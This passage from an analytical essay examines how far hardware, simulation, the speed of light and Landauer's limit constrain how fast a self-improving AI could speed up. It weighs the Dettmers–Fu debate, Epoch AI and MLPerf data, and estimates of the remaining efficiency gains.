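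A common objection is that engineers can spread simulations over many machines. Clock rates levelled off in the mid-2000s, but the number of transistors on a chip kept growing. If simulation had depended on more and more sequential steps, Moore's law should have slowed then too. Intel could have beaten the trend by buying more computers if simulation could run in parallel, but it did not. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post found it implausible that parallel software had improved at exactly the rate needed to keep Moore's law going.

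Harris first said that Intel could not generally use more processors in place of faster ones, because parallel software is hard to write and even harder to change. He later thought engineers could divide familiar simulations among many processors quite well, and that only new kinds would suffer.

Cost may also explain Intel's behaviour. If an engineer spends 30% of the working day waiting for simulations, eliminating the wait makes that engineer only 1.4 times as productive, which may not justify a huge computer. But an AI that thought a thousand times faster would spend almost all its time waiting, so spending far more on simulation would make sense. If it could divide the month of simulation evenly among ten times as many machines, the wait would fall to three days.

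Some simulations are harder to divide. Engineers can run thousands of separate tests at once, but within each test, the state of the chip in one clock cycle depends on the cycle before. If a program simulates 1,000 cycles per second, it takes 23 days to simulate one second of a 2-gigahertz chip's operation. Engineers therefore also copy designs into programmable chips, which work more like the finished product. If the programmable chip runs at a million cycles per second, the same test takes 33 minutes. No amount of hardware could test every case, since a circuit with a 128-bit input has more than 10³⁸ possible inputs. An AI that was good at mathematical proof could instead prove that parts of the design are correct for all inputs and avoid many of the tests.

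Simulation therefore probably slows hardware improvement less than manufacture does. A second thought experiment in Yudkowsky's post helps to show the difference. He imagined that the engineers, and everyone else in the economy, were software running on the chips they produced. The first doubling of speed would take 18 months. The engineers would then think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take nine months, and the one after that four and a half. The times add up to 36 months, by which point the formula gives infinite speed. Yudkowsky said physics would prevent this and the scenario was not realistic. He also assumed that robots and instruments would speed up along with the engineers.

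The table compares his scenario with one in which six of the 18 months go to manufacture and never get shorter.

| Doubling | Everything speeds up | Manufacture always takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 18 months | 18 months |
| 2nd | 9 months | 12 months |
| 3rd | 4.5 months | 9 months |
| 4th | 2.3 months | 7.5 months |
| 10th | 1 day | 6 months |
| All ten | 3 years | 7 years |

A fixed manufacturing time prevents the runaway, but ten doublings still take less than half of the 15 years they would take at a constant pace. Both columns of the table assume that each generation of chips doubles the speed of thought. By Erdil's calculation, however, NVIDIA's chips from 2017 to 2022 raised the serial speed of a single copy far more slowly. If an AI designed general-purpose chips that were no better suited to serial speed than those, each generation would let it run more copies of itself,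 but it would gain little of the acceleration shown in the table.

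## How much room physics leaves for faster machines

An AI could improve chips only as far as physics allows, however good it became at designing them. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Tim Dettmers of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI argues that chips have almost reached that limit. Other researchers estimate that chips could still become millions of times more efficient. Both claims are about how much work a chip does per dollar or per joule, so we can infer little from them about how fast a single copy of an AI could think.

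### Dettmers's argument

Dettmers complains that people who expect superintelligence treat computation as an abstract idea. A real computer has to move data to where it calculates and then combine them. Smaller transistors make combining data much more efficient but help less with moving them. His evidence is the on-chip memory of ordinary processors. Its levels all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because their data lie farther from the core. He says that a designer could easily put 10 exaFLOP/s (10 billion billion operations per second) on one chip, but that no memory could supply it with data.

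He also says that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. This is true of the delay in a plain wire on a chip. Doubling the wire's length doubles both its resistance and the charge needed to change its voltage, so a signal takes four times as long. But delay usually grows more slowly than that, because engineers place amplifiers along longer wires, which makes the delay grow only in proportion to the length, and optical links between machines carry signals at about two thirds of the speed of light.

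Dettmers also argues that GPUs have stopped improving in any way that matters. He says their performance per cost peaked around 2018, and that NVIDIA and its competitors have since added features that each give a one-time gain, such as high-bandwidth memory, circuits for multiplying small matrices, and number formats with fewer bits. Moving from 16 bits to eight and then four gave large gains, but his own research on number formats suggests that going further would only trade speed against memory. He expects improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

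Dettmers concludes from this that AI developers have one or two more years of scaling left. He thinks equal gains in a model's ability take exponentially more computation. While chips improved exponentially, developers could pay for these gains with roughly constant budgets. Without better chips, their spending would have to grow exponentially. A superintelligence would face the same costs, so he expects it to fill gaps in what AI can do without setting off runaway improvement.

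He supports this by comparing machines to the brain, which he says cannot get any bigger because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food for herself and a larger-brained child. The comparison is weak because a data centre's owner can buy more electricity. His definition of AGI also includes physical work, which he expects robots to do profitably only in limited settings. So a machine that did all of a scientist's thinking would not refute the claim in his title, though it would matter a great deal for self-improvement.

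### How much capacity goes unused

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego who leads work on kernels at Together AI, replied within days in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Fu accepts that hardware has limits but thinks AI is far from reaching them. Training runs for models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often use only about 20% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed, a share known as model FLOP utilisation. The share is often below 10% when models write for users. Fu expects better software, joint design of chips and models, and training with four-bit numbers to raise performance by another order of magnitude.

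The training figure can be checked against DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek reported training on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.66 million GPU-hours. At six operations per token for each of the 37 billion weights in use, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 340 teraFLOP/s per GPU. The GPUs were a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed, so this is 17% of their peak with eight-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for most multiplications, and 35% of their 16-bit peak. Some of the apparent waste therefore arose because shorter numbers doubled the theoretical peak without doubling the speed of real programs.

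Fu's figures weaken Dettmers's argument less than they seem to. Going from 20% to 100% would make training five times faster, and no program reaches 100%. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used for leading models has grown about fivefold a year, so the gain from perfect software would equal about one year of growth and could happen only once.

Low utilization is harder to improve when a model is generating text. In the earlier 70-billion-parameter example, generating text for a single user kept the arithmetic units busy only 0.3% of the time, and better kernels cannot remove the wait for memory. Much of the unused capacity Fu describes could therefore run more copies of an AI but could not speed up a single copy.

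Fu also argues that current models are a poor guide to what current hardware can do, because developers trained them on older chips. When he wrote, clusters of more than 100,000 latest-generation GPUs had barely begun to produce models. This objection does not depend on any estimate of physical limits, and it could be tested within a year.

Fu and Dettmers disagree less about what AI can already do. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where they debated their essays, Fu said that AI agents had become good enough to help write GPU kernels, which he considers among the hardest programming tasks. Dettmers wrote the same month that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text. His team had just trained a 32-billion-parameter model to match its larger teacher at programming on a particular company's code, using training examples that took 19 GPU-days to generate. He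 accepts that software can improve cheaply and warns that such gains could make expensive data centres a liability.

### The forecast after one year

Epoch AI found that the average dollar companies spent on chips from 2023 to 2025 bought about 49% more performance each year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). It measured performance as a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes, so doubling the speed by halving the bits doesn't count as a gain. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. At the prices in this data, Blackwell's GB300 offers about 3.6 times as much performance per dollar as the A100 from 2020.

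Dettmers was therefore wrong that performance per cost had peaked around 2018, at least for theoretical arithmetic speed. He was closer to right about memory, since the price of HBM bandwidth rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025.

His conclusion about cost also holds in a weaker form. If each year developers use five times as much computation and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much, the cost of the largest training run still grows about 3.4-fold a year. Starting from $500 million, the largest run would cost $19 billion after three years, or $63 billion if chips didn't improve. In this example, better chips delay the point at which developers run out of money by less than a year.

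NVIDIA (2026) reports more recent results for its Rubin GPUs on MLPerf, a set of shared benchmarks that measure how long a system takes to train a model to a target accuracy. Each Rubin GPU did 1.4 to 2 times as much work as a GB300 in the same time. On the DeepSeek-V3 test, 1,024 Rubin GPUs took 4.14 minutes and the same number of GB300s took 8.03. These times cover a small part of a real training run, which took DeepSeek millions of GPU-hours. Going from 256 to 1,024 Rubin GPUs kept more than 97% of the efficiency. The gain over the GB300 was only 1.4-fold on a reinforcement learning test, where the model has to write its own training text.

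Gains were larger for running finished models. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* lists up to 3.7 times the throughput of the GB300 system. It also reports that new software alone made NVIDIA's systems up to 1.6 times faster than in the previous round, which supports Fu. Koparkar's *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (2026) reports more than ten times the throughput per watt on tasks for AI agents.

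NVIDIA chose which comparisons to publish, and training speed per GPU does not account for price. If a Rubin GPU cost twice as much as a GB300, it would do no more training per dollar. Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*, observes that the company presents Rubin more as a cheaper source of AI output than as a faster chip. NVIDIA says a Rubin rack produces about ten times as many tokens per megawatt as its predecessor, at a tenth of the cost per token of the older GB200 rack. Much of this improvement comes from the design of the whole rack, which Dettmers expected to keep improving until 2026 or 2027. It is too early to say whether progress will stop then.

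In May, Lockwood (2026) sided with Dettmers in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*. Lockwood, who had supported the training of a very large model, describes how Microsoft and OpenAI built a huge supercomputer for a successor to GPT-4. The model was disappointing, and OpenAI withdrew it in July 2025. Lockwood concludes that such machines cost more than they are worth.

OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive said OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 Blackwell chips, with 400,000 more to follow. Astra set records on difficult tests of mathematics, abstract puzzles and computer use. Fu had predicted this would happen once large clusters of new chips came into use. However, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the chips,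 because OpenAI had also improved its training methods.

Huang's statement that AGI had arrived is weak evidence, because he didn't define AGI and his company sells the chips. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzle test, said it was not claiming AGI. Astra scored 99.9% on the test with OpenAI's own supporting software and 62.7% with the standard version. But Dettmers suggested in 2025 that progress might already be levelling off, and it did not. METR also found that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025, which counts against him too. His limit of one or two years runs until December 2027, so the second half of his forecast cannot be judged yet.

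### The speed of light and the size of a machine

Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and no signal can go faster. If a computer's parts share one clock and a signal has to cross the whole machine on every tick, a larger machine needs a slower clock. Erdil gives the example of a chip with an area of about 2 square kilometres. On a square of that size, light takes 3.3 microseconds to travel from the centre to a corner, so the clock could tick only about 300,000 times a second. An ordinary GPU's clock is several thousand times faster.

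| Distance a signal has to cover | Time at the speed of light | Fastest common clock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 3.3 picoseconds | 300 gigahertz |
| 3 centimetres | 0.1 nanoseconds | 10 gigahertz |
| 30 centimetres | 1 nanosecond | 1 gigahertz |
| 1 kilometre | 3.3 microseconds | 300 kilohertz |
| 18,000 kilometres | 60 milliseconds | 17 hertz |

A large machine does not need a common clock, however. Its parts can run at their own speed and exchange messages when needed, as the computers in a data centre already do. The Cerebras wafer works in a similar way. Its cores form a grid about 900 cores wide, so a message that moves one core per clock cycle takes about a microsecond to cross the wafer, well over a thousand times longer than light would take. The wafer could still set its molecular dynamics records because each atom mainly affects its neighbours, so few messages have to go far.

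Even without a common clock, a thought that needs information from both ends of the machine can advance only as fast as messages cross it. Each part could think quickly on its own, but the machine would then behave more like a group of minds than like one fast mind.

Anders Sandberg examined this trade-off between size and speed in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999), a paper about "Jupiter brains", hypothetical computers the size of planets. One of his designs, called Zeus, is a nearly solid sphere of diamond-like material 18,000 kilometres across, about 1.4 times the diameter of the Earth. Its memory and the total work it did per second would be immense. But a message from one side to the other would take at least 60 milliseconds, so a line of thought that involved the whole sphere could take at most 17 steps per second, compared with about 100 for a human brain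 by Cannell's estimate.

The trade is less severe for smaller increases in size. At the same density, a machine with a thousand times more parts is only ten times wider, so its longest delay grows tenfold. The larger machine is also harder to cool, because it produces heat throughout its volume but loses it through its surface, which is only a hundred times larger. Unless the designer leaves gaps for coolant, which would make the machine wider still, each part can give off only a tenth as much heat as before, so it would have to do fewer operations per second or use less energy for each.

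### The least energy a calculation can use

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing a bit of information must give off a minimum amount of heat. A box that contains a single gas molecule shows why. Suppose the molecule represents a 0 when it is in the left half of the box and a 1 when it is in the right half. To erase the bit, an operator has to bring the molecule to the left half without knowing where it started, for example by pushing a piston in from the right. At temperature *T*, a single molecule in a volume *V* exerts a pressure of *kT*/*V*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Adding up the work of the piston as it halves the volume gives:

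minimum energy per erased bit = *kT* ln 2

The molecule has no more energy at the end than at the start, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the heat is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule can therefore erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, use this to calculate a limit on the energy efficiency of AI chips. An operation on two eight-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and puts out eight, so it loses at least eight bits. They round this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps, which gives at most 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. They estimate that today's chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, so chips could become about three million times more efficient. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, lists the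 H100 at up to 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule with 16-bit numbers, which would leave room for that chip's efficiency to improve by a factor of roughly ten million.

Conventional chips could not reach Landauer's minimum. They store each bit as a small amount of energy and lose that energy when the bit changes. If the energy were only *kT* ln 2, random heat would flip the bit about half the time. At 40*kT*, the chance of a flip each time is less than one in 10¹⁷, but this requires almost 60 times Landauer's minimum. That reduces the possible improvement from a factor of three million to about 50,000.

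Most of the energy in a current chip goes to moving data, which Landauer's limit does not cover. Fetching 64 bits from HBM takes about 200 picojoules, a billion times the minimum energy for erasing them. Physics sets no comparable minimum for moving a bit, so designers can keep reducing this energy by shortening the distance or storing the weights where the chip uses them.

A computer could also avoid Landauer's limit by never erasing anything. In reversible computing, each operation keeps enough information to be undone, and the circuit recovers most of its energy instead of turning it into heat. A circuit that runs ten times more slowly typically loses about a tenth as much energy per operation. An operator could use such circuits to run far more copies of an AI on the same power supply, but each copy would think more slowly unless its designers made up for the lost speed elsewhere.

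### How many orders of magnitude remain

Davidson and colleagues give rough estimates of the room left for improvement in all three feedback loops, measured in effective compute. The last column of the table is a judgment based on the limits in earlier sections, not one of their estimates.

| Source of improvement | Estimated room | Effect on the speed of one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 10 trillion times | Possibly large, if models need fewer steps or fewer weights |
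| Better chips of the current kind | 200 times | Depends on whether delays also get shorter |
| Chips near Landauer's limit | 3 million times, including the 200 | Depends on whether delays also get shorter |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | 300,000 times | Small beyond the best number of chips |
| More chips, with all the sun's energy | A further billion times | None, because messages would take minutes |

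The 200-fold figure for chips comes from Epoch AI. Rahman's data show efficiency growing by 40% a year, and at that rate chips would achieve the full 200-fold gain in about 16 years. Reaching Landauer's limit would take about 44 years. An AI might get there sooner, but after the first 200-fold gain it would need new kinds of device and factories able to make them.

For chip production, Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. They suppose that this share could rise 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could increase energy supply about 3,000-fold. Collectors in space could multiply the supply by another billion by capturing all the sun's light. If the collectors circled the sun at the Earth's distance, a message would take about 17 minutes to travel from one side to the other.

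The software estimate is the largest and the least certain. It starts from the estimated 10²⁴ operations a human brain performs while it grows up and learns. It compares this with a guess that a future GPT-6 would need 10²⁹, and treats the 100,000-fold gap as the room for catching up with the brain. It then multiplies that gap by between 10,000 and a trillion, because people spend little of their lives in focused study, could learn from much better material, and have brains that evolution shaped under many unrelated constraints. The total is between 10⁹ and 10¹⁷, with 10¹³ in the middle.

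The real GPT-6 allows a partial check of the estimate by Davidson and colleagues. If each of 100,000 Blackwell chips did 10 petaFLOP/s, about its peak with four-bit numbers, they would take three years to do 10²⁹ operations. In a 100-day run, they would do less than 10²⁸. Unless OpenAI used far more chips than Huang's statement suggests, GPT-6 Astra needed at most a tenth of the computation that Davidson and colleagues assumed. If it is about as capable as the model they had in mind, the room left for better software is also at most a tenth of their estimate. That would still leave room for about a trillionfold improvement. Nobody knows whether researchers could find improvements on that scale, since the estimate shows only that the brain and physics do not seem to rule them out.

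### How much faster could one copy get?

A chip that is three million times more efficient could run three million times as many copies of an AI on the same power, without speeding up any of them. The delays in a single pass through a model are a better guide to how fast each copy can run. In calculations by Davies and colleagues, Llama 3.1 405B on 128 chips needed 378 all-reduces per token, at 1.5 microseconds each.

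Light could cross a rack 2 metres wide in 6.7 nanoseconds, less than 1/200 of the time one of those all-reduces takes. If messages took no longer than that, all 378 all-reduces would take 2.5 microseconds. In the 30 microseconds that a common method takes for an all-reduce on H100s, light could travel 9 kilometres. For a model that fits in one rack, nearly all of the delay therefore comes from overhead that engineers can keep reducing, not from the speed of light.

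The model also has to do its arithmetic in order. For each output of many of its matrices, it adds up 16,384 products, which takes at least 14 rounds of adding in pairs. Counting the other operations, each layer needs very roughly 100 steps in a row. At a nanosecond per step, the 126 layers take about 13 microseconds. Including the time for messages, each token takes about 15 microseconds, which allows some 65,000 tokens per second. That is about 85 times the 776 that Davies and colleagues calculated.

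This estimate assumes that the weights are already stored where the chip uses them, as in Taalas's hardwired chip, the HC1. At the HC1's density, the whole model would fill about 50 chips, which could fit in a rack. The HC1 reaches 17,000 tokens per second with a model that has a quarter as many layers, so the estimate is demanding but not absurd. Faster transistors would raise the estimate. Single transistors have run at several hundred gigahertz in laboratories, but a chip with billions of them running at that rate would produce far too much heat. If chips were more efficient, designers could use some of the saved energy to run the clock faster.

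Better software could raise serial speed further by making models smaller. The computation needed for training grows with both the number of weights and the number of tokens. If researchers cut that computation a millionfold and split the reduction evenly between the two, a model would need a thousand times fewer weights. It would run about 32 times faster on the same kind of chip, according to Erdil's square-root rule. The rule describes ordinary language models on GPUs and might not hold for designs so different from today's.
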